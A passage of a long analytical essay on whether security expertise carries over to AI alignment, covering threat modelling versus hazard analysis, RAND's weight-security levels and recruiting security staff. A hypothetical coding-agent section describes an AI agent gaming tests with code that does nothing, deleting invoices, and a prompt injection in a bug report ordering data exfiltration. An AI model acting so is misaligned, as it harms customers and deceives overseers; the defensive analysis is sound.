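If people can't learn the mindset, employers have to find those who already have it. Schneier thought it far harder to teach than any technical subject, but he ended the same essay by saying that anyone could practise it, for example by asking how they would follow the letter of a law while getting around its spirit. In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral says that thinking like an adversary is easier to teach than the rest of the mindset but still "hard to teach in an absolute sense." She compares it to programming, which some children pick up at five from a page of code and some adults struggle with at 25. She expects people to get better at both with practice.

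Neither of them had data. One reader of the dialogue, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, pointed out that the exam scores had a single peak. He would have expected two if people either had the ability or lacked it. This is weak evidence that the ability can be taught, because traits that can't be taught, such as adult height, also cluster around the middle. An exam may also test facts more than habits of mind.

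His story about a former employer is more persuasive. An attack on the company's website succeeded because an engineer had used the standard function for printing text on a page instead of the company's special one, which made the text harmless. Anyone could have found the mistake by searching the code for every use of the standard function, but nobody had. That job requires patience and an employer who will pay for it, but no rare talent.

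Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 computer science students work on a simple adventure game that gives players a passcode when they pause, so they can return to the same point later. Each student had an hour to write the passcode system and secure the game, knowing that players would try to cheat, and talked aloud while working. Only two had taken a course related to security.

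Thirteen of the 15 students showed some awareness of threats, 13 designed at least one defence, and eight tried out attacks. One student saw almost immediately that each level offers two health upgrades, so a player who has just reached the third level can have at most four, and a passcode for six must be forged.

Their defences were often poor. Three students hid the passcode by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along, and one of them guessed that this was "completely useless by most cryptographic standards". One of the two who had studied cryptography did not apply what he had learned in the course even to this small game. He decided against using encryption partly because he thought it would not work on numbers that weren't prime, but ordinary encryption works on any data.

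Jensen and colleagues were studying how the students thought, so they did not grade the security of the code. They had also told the students to expect cheats, so the students did not have to notice that possibility themselves, which Schneier considered the most important part. The study is good evidence that many programmers have parts of the mindset before being taught it, but it does not show how much they could gain from teaching.

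### Harm in two directions

A method might carry over more easily than a talent, because people can write it down. But Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers had been borrowing methods without noticing what each was for. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023.

Security teams use threat modelling to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety engineers use hazard analysis to keep the system from harming what is around it. A hazard is a condition that can lead the system to cause harm, and engineers assess its risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. Khlaaf thinks hazard analysis is the better starting point for addressing harm that an AI model might do to people. Because a threat can count as one kind of hazard, hazard analysis can include threat modelling.

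Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car whose specification requires it to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than two metres per second squared. Without that rule, the car could do what its makers asked and still cause a crash. Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety because what the makers intend may itself harm somebody else.

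On this point she is closer to Yudkowsky than their terms suggest. He too feared systems that do harm while working as designed, and any hazard analysis would include Bur's AI and its fatal answer to the patient. Yudkowsky calls the search for such failures security mindset, and Khlaaf calls it system safety. They differ over how to handle the failures they find. Khlaaf would estimate a failure's probability and severity and decide how much risk is tolerable, while Yudkowsky would try to redesign the system so that those estimates aren't needed.

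Khlaaf admits that her field's methods fit AI imperfectly. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks and calculate how long a machine will run between failures. Software doesn't wear out at random. A bug appears whenever the conditions for it arise, so an average failure rate may not help much in predicting the next failure. Coral makes much the same point with the arithmetic about random inputs. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers can't reliably estimate the probability of many of the resulting hazards.

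Khlaaf's remedy is for AI developers to state the conditions in which a system can operate, as makers of self-driving cars do, and to assess each use separately. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. This approach would work well for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, but it helps less with the systems that worry alignment researchers most, whose makers want them to do almost any job.

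Borrowed terms can also change meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which Khlaaf says is closer to stress testing.

### Noise and Eve

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate the two fields by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attack.

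Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 250 over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, which in a very simple scheme could be the last digit of the sum of the number's digits, here 7. If noise turns 250 into 260, Bob calculates 8 instead of 7 and asks her to send the number again. But Eve, who is tampering with the line, can change 250 to 950 and the checksum to 4, and Bob's check will pass. To detect this kind of change, they need an authentication code, which Alice calculates with a secret key that only she and Bob have.

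The example shows that a defence against accidents may be worthless against an attacker. It is less clear that intent makes the difference. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem because nobody means any harm. Yet if developers reward an AI whenever Bob's check passes, it may learn to send wrong numbers with matching checksums, as Eve did. The checksum fails because something is searching for a way past it, which was Coral's point about optimization. Sorting problems by intent may help a company assign them to departments, but it is a poor guide to which defences will work.

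### A coding agent on the company's servers

Suppose the imaginary company gives an AI coding agent access to its servers. The agent reads bug reports, changes the code, runs the tests and installs the new version. It has login details for the website and the customer database so that it can do this work.

The security team makes a threat model for protecting the source code, the customers' data and the agent's login details from criminals, resentful employees and anyone who has tampered with a supplier's software. The team worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A stranger could file a bug report that ends by telling the agent to copy the customer database to an outside address, and the agent might obey. The team therefore blocks the agent from contacting any machine that isn't on a short list, and limits its login to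 the few customer records it needs.

A safety engineer would begin with the losses the company wants to avoid, such as missing records or wrong charges, and ask how the agent could cause them during ordinary work. If asked to free disk space, the agent might delete the only copies of last month's invoices. If asked to make the tests pass, it might write code that satisfies the tests and does nothing else, as many agents in Vaid's experiments did.

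Such accidents can be too rare to show up in a trial. Say the agent carries out 200 tasks a day and does serious damage in one out of 10,000. In a trial of ten working days it would complete 2,000 tasks, and the chance of seeing no serious damage would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. In a year of 250 working days it would complete 50,000 tasks and do serious damage about five times. The engineer might therefore add a safety requirement like the one for the car, forbidding the agent to delete anything until it has confirmed that a working backup exists.

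| What goes wrong | Would a threat model include it? | Would a hazard analysis include it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug report contains hidden orders to copy customer data | Yes | Only if the engineer counts attacks as hazards |
| A thief uses the agent's login details | Yes | Only if the engineer counts attacks as hazards |
| The agent deletes invoices to free disk space | No, because there is no attacker | Yes |
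| The agent writes code that passes the tests but charges customers twice | No, because there is no attacker | Yes |
| A competitor files a false report, and the agent shuts down the website to fix the supposed fault | Yes, starting from the false report | Yes, starting from the shutdown |

Some defences work against both attacks and mistakes. A login that can't delete records limits the damage whether somebody has tricked the agent or the agent has made a mistake. Others help with only one. Accepting bug reports only from verified customers would keep out most strangers, but it wouldn't help with the invoices. Asking a manager to approve each deletion would catch many honest mistakes, but an attacker could make a harmful request look routine.

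Lin and colleagues warn that a fix in one field can also cause problems in the other. If the team stops prompt injection by making the agent ignore every instruction in a bug report, the agent may also ignore a customer's warning not to touch a certain folder. Both methods apply when the company treats the agent itself as a possible insider threat, with legitimate access and perhaps aims of its own.

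Khlaaf is right that a hazard analysis can include every row of the table. But an engineer who had never heard of prompt injection would probably not have thought of the first row, and a security analyst used to looking for intruders might easily have missed the invoices. Either of them could learn the methods in a week, but learning which hazards to list takes much longer.

### An experiment on transfer

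Researchers could measure whether skill at security carries over to alignment by adapting "Build-It, Break-It, Fix-It" contests, on which Jensen and colleagues based their task. In these contests, teams write a program, attack one another's programs and then repair their own. In an alignment version, each team would design a task and a scoring rule for training a small AI model. The other teams would predict how a model could score well without doing the task properly. The organisers would then train several models on each design and see which cheats appeared.

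Some of the designs should have no serious flaw that the organisers know of, and teams should lose points for false alarms. Otherwise the contest would reward people who suspect everything. Teams should also rank the flaws they find by how much damage each would do, which would test whether they can evaluate flaws as well as notice them.

Security professionals, alignment researchers, safety engineers and ordinary programmers would all enter both a conventional security contest and the alignment version. The most informative comparison would be between security professionals and programmers who know equally little about machine learning and score equally well on a test of general reasoning. If the security professionals were still better at predicting the cheats, something specific to security would have carried over. If they weren't, their reputation for this skill might be due more to general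 intelligence.

The researchers could also check whether a person's score in one contest predicts their score in the other. A correlation of 0.3 would be modest but useful to a recruiter. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 85 people, or four times as many as Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed.

A correlation would not show that learning security makes anyone better at alignment, since the same people may be drawn to both. A university could test whether it does by randomly assigning students to a course in security or an equally demanding course in another subject, then entering all of them in the alignment contest. Jensen and colleagues think that a single contest and a few lectures could develop the mindset. If they are right, the experiment would be cheap. A clear result would also help people choosing a career. *we need non cybersecurity people too*, for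 example, advises security and IT specialists to consider staying in their field rather than retraining as machine learning researchers, and that advice is easier to defend if their skills carry over poorly.

Researchers would need to test methods separately. They could describe the coding agent to several dozen teams, give each team the same number of hours, and tell a third of them to use threat modelling, a third hazard analysis, and a third both. They would then run the agent for some months on a copy of the company's servers, with hired attackers trying to get in, and count how many of the incidents each team had predicted.

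## What safety advocates came to expect

When organisations worried about catastrophic risk began looking for security staff, they had no such experiments to draw on. They had to guess how far skill at security overlapped with skill at alignment, and they were already using the phrase "security mindset" for both. A critic might suspect that this led safety advocates to believe, wrongly, that a thoughtful outsider could soon learn security, that protection is worthless unless it is complete, and that security experts would share their worry about AI. The advocates' own writings support parts of this suspicion, but the rest is inference about what readers took from those writings.

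### One phrase for two jobs

When Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in 2013, the security mindset was a trait to look for in researchers, who didn't need to know about networks to do their job.

Six years later, Zabel and Muehlhauser reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that some researchers considered security expertise or a "security mindset" important for alignment "in a fairly general sense". Their footnote cites MIRI's 2013 post, Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset and Yudkowsky's two dialogues. They also wrote that someone protecting the systems of an AI lab or a biosecurity group should ideally have, besides a technical background, a security mindset, discretion, and a willingness to do confidential work for long periods.

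The phrase "security mindset" covered both a researcher who finds a hole in a theory and an officer who keeps spies out of a laboratory. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that security professionals often have the mindset, perhaps partly because of their training and experience. If so, alignment researchers could learn from them, but a newcomer to security might not have the mindset for some years.

### Retraining outsiders

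Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that some people who already cared about global catastrophic risks would learn security and then work for the organisations that needed it. Their best guess was that these people should train on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps in a government agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They put demand in 2019 at roughly 3 to 15 people, mostly for work on AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years, and considered it at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

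Safety advocates wanted converts for practical reasons that did not depend on the security mindset. Their search for an expert had failed, and they expected people who already worried about catastrophe to find the jobs more attractive and to concentrate on attacks by states. They also thought such people might be better at forecasting and estimating cost-effectiveness.

Zabel and Muehlhauser warned that they expected the training to be very challenging and did not know how many people would succeed. They wanted only people who could accept ending up in an ordinary security job. But one of them was fairly encouraging when a reader asked whether the job merely ruled out people who had struggled with maths at school or needed ability four standard deviations above the average, which is about one person in 30,000. The answer was "something closer to the former". Another reader, who already worked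 at Google, wrote that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation there as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday.

A third reader, who had done a little security work and once tried to hire a security officer, was more doubtful. They thought it might be much harder to become good at security by choosing it as a career than to become good at machine learning that way, especially in broad roles. Someone who learned to secure web browsers, for example, might still have trouble applying the lessons to biosecurity. It might therefore be worth persuading people already advanced in security to care about catastrophic risks.

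80,000 Hours later moved towards that view. In January 2023, its career review by Jarrah Bloomfield still advised beginners to take free online courses, get a first job on an IT help desk, and spend a few years at a company with good security practices. The review treated enjoying the security mindset as a sign that the work might suit someone, but not as a requirement for getting started. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours recommends the work mainly to people with security experience, because they can learn what they need to know about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. One reason is that the security mindset takes time and practice to develop, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend that time.

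The argument from urgency doesn't show that the earlier advice was wrong. Someone who began training in 2019 would now have seven years' experience and be the kind of candidate that 80,000 Hours wants. The 2026 review also keeps some advice for beginners, such as quickly learning one narrow subfield. To judge the 2019 advice, one would need to know how many people followed it and how many of them ended up protecting an organisation that mattered.

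The forecast of roles has done better than its cautious wording might suggest. Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that about 120 people had made significant progress on a group of neglected AI security problems with existential risk in mind, or the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Both figures are above 25, with some years of the forecast left to run, but only the first is above 75. The comparison is rough, because Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast demand for security experts in both AI and biosecurity, whereas Chaver estimated how many people had contributed to certain problems in AI.

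Anyone who learned the phrase "security mindset" from Coral in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* had good reason to be pessimistic about retraining. She calls the mindset a talent distinct from both general intelligence and programming ability. She doesn't think any level of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia, and she mocks the idea of giving people such a rare skill by talking at them. The dialogues therefore give reason to doubt that the phrase is to blame for any overconfidence about retraining. It is only a guess that people who pride themselves on thinking carefully would hear security described as chiefly a way of thinking and assume they were halfway there.

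### All or nothing

The dialogues offer further support for the idea that security is all or nothing. Coral says that people who don't show ordinary paranoia unprompted "cannot do security, period." She considers a project to build a secure operating system "totally, irretrievably doomed" if it starts without the right person in charge. She also denies that anyone can add security to a finished product.

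Coral judges websites just as harshly. Many require a password to mix capitals, small letters and numbers, so they accept "Password1!" and reject "correct horse battery staple". The second is much harder to guess if the words are chosen at random, since four words from a list of 2,000 give 16 trillion combinations. Coral concludes from this one rule that nobody at the company consulted a real professional, or that the bosses ignored one. A working security professional might dislike the rule just as much and still want to know what else protects the accounts.

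RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. Weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and they contain most of what makes it valuable. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than a cent per thousand words.

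| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior security staff at AI companies. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. In general, RAND put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it blocks. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a lab that wants to keep out only criminals and disgruntled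 staff can skip some expensive measures. RAND describes the classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, and it adjusted the levels after further discussion with the experts.

The phrase "security mindset" also appears in RAND's requirements for the second level, where managers are supposed to promote it among their staff. Here it means little more than getting everyone to take security seriously, and a company can meet the requirement without employing anyone like Coral.

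The levels retain some of Coral's strictness, however. Each level includes the ones below it, and RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others. From the third level upwards, defenders have to assume that the attacker has access or abilities they did not expect. Even a defence that usually works may not be enough, because the scores refer to a single operation. If an attack has a 2% chance of success and a lab faces 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

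RAND has since extended the approach to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. It again proposes five levels and concludes that a lab can make meaningful improvements at every one. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. A lab would have to decide whether protecting a given secret is worth that much disruption, the same kind of decision as whether to replace the old computer in the warehouse.

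Some people who worked on both security and AI risk also saw security as a matter of degree. In 2022 a member of Anthropic's security team and an AI governance researcher argued that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would need an extraordinary effort to keep out the most capable states. They accepted that most past attempts to secure such complex systems had failed. In the discussion that followed, one of them called success an untested hypothesis. This writer thought that an ordinary technology company could not do it but a project with enough resources might, and that it was worth finding out because many plans for alignment would fail if nobody could secure the work. In the meantime, the two recommended basic measures such as up-to-date software and stronger logins, which would be pointless if security were all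 or nothing.

A former security developer in the Israeli army made a similar point in the discussion of Bloomfield's review, arguing that defenders should aim to make an attack very expensive, since nobody can make it impossible. He wanted organisations to have a head of security who could tell the chief executive that stealing all their intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000. This is a useful way to think about criminals, but RAND cautions against relying on it for states. An intelligence agency may spend a lot of money developing a way into a common web browser, but it can use the same method against many targets, so each additional theft costs it far less than the method cost to develop.

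The all-or-nothing view is clear in Coral's speeches but much harder to find in the wider community. Even Coral makes exceptions for software that can't do much damage, and she is mostly talking about projects with no precedent. People close to the safety community helped with RAND's scheme for securing AI by degrees, the best-known of its kind. RAND's acknowledgements include Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the security mindset, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, though RAND notes that the experts it consulted don't all support every conclusion. Chaver says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since referred to the scheme in their safety policies.

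### Whether security experts would agree

Neither Yudkowsky nor Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that security experts would naturally come to worry about alignment. Yudkowsky's dialogues could give that impression, though, because he gives his own opinions to Coral, a security professional. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral tells Amber that any security professional would laugh at her hope that careful work might be quicker than careless work, and invites her to ask one, which could easily suggest that the whole profession agreed with Coral.

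elspood's support makes this more plausible, but other evidence points the other way. The reader who had once tried to hire a security officer told Zabel and Muehlhauser that many acquaintances in infosec thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks, for a variety of reasons. Yet many of these same people feared that mass surveillance could lead to a totalitarian state that would be very hard to remove. They were evidently willing to think about extreme outcomes, but worried about different ones. Schoenmakers and colleagues had found that judging how much a flaw matters is a separate part of the mindset from noticing it, and two people who are equally quick to notice flaws can easily disagree about which could end in catastrophe.

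Professional habit can also limit which harms an expert considers. In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, a participant recalled asking the security chief of a large technology company about the danger of someone stealing powerful AI from a start-up. The chief's recommendations included cyber insurance for AI labs. The participant objected that insurance would not stop a foreign government from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The chief's first reaction was that nobody could sue the lab for that anyway, though the chief did agree with the objection. The participant did not consider this callous, because security chiefs normally protect a company's survival and success, and this one was not used to thinking about harm to anybody else.

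Zabel and Muehlhauser also reported struggling to find experienced experts who readily adapted their usual thinking to unusual threat models. They asked people who shared their concerns to become security experts, which they would have had less reason to do if they had expected existing experts to share those concerns. 80,000 Hours now writes that security professionals have "exactly the right skills" for stopping a misaligned AI, but that claim is about their abilities, not their concerns. It also lists a focus on catastrophic risks as something that helps a candidate, which suggests it doesn't expect every good candidate to have one.

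### The case that few people were confused

Writers who borrowed the phrase "security mindset" usually treated AI alignment and information security as separate activities. Arbital states that the mindsets for AI safety and computer security have much in common "despite the different target tasks". *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) provides better evidence of the separation. It describes six conditions that a project building AGI would probably have to meet for a realistic chance of preventing catastrophe. *July 2022 newsletter* (Bensinger, 2022) lists strong "opsec", or operational security, and "alignment mindset" as separate conditions. The other four are trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep research private, a commitment to the common good, and enough resources.

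A project could meet either of the first two conditions without the other. A project with good opsec but no alignment mindset would carefully guard a system that might turn out to be dangerous. One with an alignment mindset but poor opsec might design a safe system and lose the research to a thief who then builds it without the safety features.

Yudkowsky made this distinction in a document he wrote in 2017, the year he published the dialogues, so it was not a later response to critics. MIRI released the document almost unedited in May 2022. Rob Bensinger, who published it for him, also quoted a strategy summary that MIRI had shared in 2017. Its version of the list has strong opsec, "security mindset" and a heavy emphasis on alignment work as three separate items, so MIRI was already treating security mindset as different from keeping secrets safe.

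Zabel and Muehlhauser also distinguished research from implementation, and introduced the research uses of security expertise with the words "somewhat separately". Alignment was only one of these uses. Another was to study how AI might automate both cyberattacks and defence. They also thought cryptography might help rival AI projects cooperate by letting each prove to the others something about its work, such as how it was using its computers. A mathematician could research this without doing any practical security work.

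All this makes it unlikely that the leading writers confused the two activities, but it is weaker evidence about people who saw the phrase in a list of desirable qualities or heard it from a friend. A reader of the dialogues who later saw "security mindset" among the qualifications for an infosec career might well have thought of Coral, while the employer wanted someone who would notice a forgotten account. Only a survey of such readers could show how often that happened.

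### What "security" means now

Recent writers have had to define "security" explicitly because the word has acquired more meanings. Chaver's post uses the classical definition, which is protecting information systems against unauthorised use. Chaver sets aside the newer use of "AI security" in policy circles to mean what used to be called "AI safety", and excludes work that depends heavily on machine learning research, such as training models to be aligned.

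The post shortlists five problems that need more people. Labs have to stop anyone from stealing or tampering with their models, and to control who may use them for dangerous purposes. Governments and companies need ways to check what others are doing with their computing power. Labs also need safe ways to use AI systems they don't fully trust, and ways to catch any AI that starts running without permission. The last problem seems especially short of people, with one to five contributors by Chaver's estimate. Chaver left securing critical infrastructure off the shortlist because it already gets more attention, with an estimated 150 to 200 contributors.

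Two of the five problems treat the AI itself as a possible intruder. This adds misalignment to an otherwise ordinary threat model, so a security engineer can work on it without deciding how likely it is or why training might produce it. Chaver thinks the shortlist matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. He also acknowledges the objection, close to Arbital's position, that a superintelligence would get past any such protection, so people should work only on alignment. Chaver considers this reasonable, but it applies mainly to systems far beyond human ability, and good controls might still catch a weaker one.

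The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

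Security here means national security and public protection. It has little to do with Coral's way of thinking, and it is much broader than protecting a company's computers. It also includes threats without a human attacker. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. An institute with "security" in its name therefore kept part of the alignment problem within its remit, although Lin and colleagues would classify an AI's unintended aims as a safety problem.

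## Friction between security professionals and recruiters

Organisations worried about catastrophic risk often failed to find security professionals who would work for them. Most of the evidence about why is anecdotal, drawn from a few recruiters' memories, comments under blog posts, and essays by people who sell security advice or training. People whose hiring went smoothly also had less reason to write about it. The accounts do show what each side complained about, and few of the complaints have much to do with the security mindset.

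### A job that nobody wanted

Open Philanthropy wanted a security expert to help the organisations it funded, but had still not found one by 2019. The expert would judge which protections were feasible and how far they would deter an attacker, help install them, and bring more people into the field.

Zabel and Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the failure. Senior professionals repeatedly told them that it was a seller's market. A talented expert could earn a six- or seven-figure salary running a large team at a technology company, working on problems their peers admired. Open Philanthropy offered less prestige and a job with no standard title, which might worry candidates thinking about their next job. Its staff also knew too little about security to judge the candidates well.

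The recruiters also had their own reasons to be cautious. Whoever they hired would probably learn secrets and know where the relevant systems were weak. And because Open Philanthropy funded the organisations the hire would advise, those organisations might feel obliged to work with someone they had doubts about.

Holden Karnofsky often heard the objection that alignment may need unusual people, but security is an established profession, so AI companies can simply hire the best. In an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, he answered that the search for security staff was the worst "hiring nightmare" he had ever seen. When he asked a security professional to look out for candidates, the professional laughed and said that everyone asked for that, and that all the good people already had exciting, highly paid jobs in which they barely had to work.

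One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. This reader thought Open Philanthropy could probably find someone for $200 an hour or more to protect even an unusual cloud server setup. The reply was that Open Philanthropy needed something closer to a security officer. This person would think through unusual threat models, perhaps including attacks by states, adapt software to fit them, learn how much inconvenience staff would tolerate, and train the staff. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs.

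Another reader worked at a company with at least ten security teams, each apparently fairly specialised. Open Philanthropy wanted one person who could do a bit of everything, and each extra condition shrank the pool. Suppose 1,000 professionals have the necessary skills. If one in ten would consider moving, and one in five of those would accept such an odd job, 20 remain. If one in ten of those cares enough about the cause to accept less money and prestige, two remain, and the employer may trust only one of them with its secrets. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a large profession can yield very few candidates. An employer that could match the market's pay and prestige would not need candidates to care about the cause, and if it trusted half of the 20, it would have ten to choose from.

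In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and a colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team at one point in 2022. By August 2025 the company could send a chief information security officer and a security engineer to speak at a conference. It had become far richer and better known, but it also had far more to protect.

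### Forms, links and contractors

Zabel and Muehlhauser's post invited people with security experience to fill in an online form. One commenter complained that Google hosted the form and required a Google account just to read it. The commenter wrote that people who are good at security often care about privacy and that Google makes its money from personal data, so some of the best candidates would not fill it in. The commenter pasted the questions into the thread and left where to send the answers "as an exercise for the reader."

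Both sides had sensible threat models. Zabel and Muehlhauser worried about states, and Bruce Schneier told 80,000 Hours that Google was probably secure against most attacks by states, having strengthened its defences after both Chinese and American spies got in. The commenter was worried about Google itself. Providing an email address would have solved the problem, but nobody had asked beforehand whom the applicants might want to avoid. The number of people the form put off is unknown.

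Further down the thread, somebody linked to a collection of security guides for beginners. A reader refused to click on the link because the web address contained the word "malicious". The site was the blog of a security professional with a sense of humour. Ben Pace of LessWrong eventually opened it and promised the others that it was safe.

Contractors did more harm in another story, told by the participant who had heard a security chief recommend cyber insurance for AI labs. A company with altruistic goals hired them to help prevent any break-in that would stop it from achieving its mission. They proposed and wrote a standard security policy, the kind that helps a business reassure its customers. In it, they told the staff to follow the rules for the good of the company and not to be the reason it lost a sale.

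Although the company had explained its motives clearly, the participant sympathised with the contractors, since many companies claim to care about a mission more than money and few mean it. The contractors had delivered what most of their clients pay for. The participant thought contractors were fine for tasks that need expertise but little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. Others in the discussion proposed a consultancy that would brief contractors for several organisations, or a head of security inside each organisation with the power to make decisions.

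Someone also mentioned that outsourcing the accounts had caused similar trouble. The comparison is useful because nobody in AI safety claims to have borrowed a way of thinking from accountants. A specialist in any field who normally serves businesses may misread an unusual client.

People outside security distrust recruiters too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." Academics in machine learning already know the subject and share much of its vocabulary with safety researchers, so neither ignorance of AI nor a misunderstanding about security can explain their reaction.

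### The iPhone before the Terminator

A commenter told Zabel and Muehlhauser that many infosec people rejected effective altruists' worries about catastrophe. Another reader asked what the objections were, but nobody answered in the thread, so the best-known report of the profession's scepticism doesn't include the reasons for it.

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Schneier urged listeners to join computer security because they were worried about the iPhone, not the Terminator. Attackers can already fool or steal machine learning systems, and some systems make decisions that nobody can explain. He expected these problems to grow once such systems were steering cars. He didn't dismiss future risks but saw no need to start from them, and he thought research on current problems would help later.

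He also disagreed with his hosts about careers. He said students always asked him for the best path, and he told them not to use the word "best". They should explore the field and do whatever made them glad to get up in the morning, because somebody had to do all the other jobs too. 80,000 Hours aims to help people find the careers that do the most good. A recruiter who says that one security job matters far more than the rest is therefore making unfamiliar claims about both AI and how to choose work.

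Security professionals have publicly criticised AI safety practice, though they usually target AI companies and governments. In February 2025, the hacker conference DEF CON published its first *Hackers' Almanack*, whose opening chapter is called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". According to the introduction, the community backs such language with demonstrations, following its rule of "POC or GTFO".

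In the demonstration, nearly 500 people looked for weaknesses in how developers evaluate an AI model. The organisers paid a total of $7,850 to 48 of them, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations. Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, concluded that outsiders cannot properly test a model unless its makers clearly state what it is supposed to do. Evaluations check for known problems, and no team can think of every use. He wanted AI companies to handle flaws as the software industry does, where anyone can report one and a shared catalogue has listed them since 1999.

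Parts of this could have come from Coral. The *Almanack* complains that a collection of clever hacks has never made a system secure, and asks developers to design security in from the start. But Cattell assumes that language models will always have exploitable flaws, and he aims "to make any such break expensive and short lived." That is reasonable for a chatbot that someone tricks into writing malicious code, but Yudkowsky is concerned with a system that needs to break out only once.

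Cattell also blamed his own profession, writing that the wider security community does not understand AI security. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) noted that the report appeared as technology companies and the Trump administration were giving AI safety less priority. Recruiters could fairly read the report as an offer of help.

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who objected to the borrowing of threat modelling, has been much less friendly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) begin with the thresholds of acceptable risk that engineers worked out for nuclear systems during the Cold War. They accuse people who talk about "existential" risk from AI of helping to push such thresholds aside. The podcast *Computer Says Kill* advertised its episode with Khlaaf as being about the "AI safety circus" and its sham benchmarks.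 Clearer recruiting would not remove this disagreement, because Khlaaf knows what AI safety groups mean and thinks their work makes people less safe.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

Harriet Farlow has worked on both sides. She was a data scientist in Australia's defence department and by 2023 was acting technical director of the AI hub at its signals intelligence agency. That year she founded Mileva Security Labs to help organisations protect their AI systems. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she said this was a poor business model at first because she was asking people to care about something they had never heard of, and the only evidence was classified.

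In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), Farlow distinguishes three uses of the phrase "AI security":

- protecting AI systems from people who try to manipulate them
- using AI to attack or defend other computers
- protecting the leading labs so that foreign states cannot steal their models

Her work is mostly of the first kind. When effective altruists became interested in AI security, she found that they usually meant the third. A lab that kept every intruder out might still sell a model that leaks medical records in response to a cleverly worded question, and no single patch can fix that. She had often felt close to the AI safety community, but its members tended to regard her work as too short-term to count. Many security people thought of AI safety talk as "Terminator doom stuff".

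In another post from 2026, she tried to explain why so few of the world's five million or so security professionals take an interest in AI safety. Vendors had been selling them products advertised as revolutionary AI for more than a decade, and she joked that most of these were Excel macros. Security professionals also read different blogs and go to different conferences from people in AI safety. Those who defend companies are mainly worried about ransomware. Their employers decide what training to pay for, and are much more likely to pay because of a regulation than because of an argument about extinction.

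Farlow therefore thinks that compliance, which many security people find tedious, may be the best way to get them into AI safety. New rules create budgets for training, and some of the people who take it later work on larger problems. Her firm advertises its course as useful for governance and employability, but students also build a machine learning model and attack it. She writes that they are invariably alarmed about AI safety by the end. She admits that her view may be biased, since she runs the course and many of the professionals she meets have paid for it.

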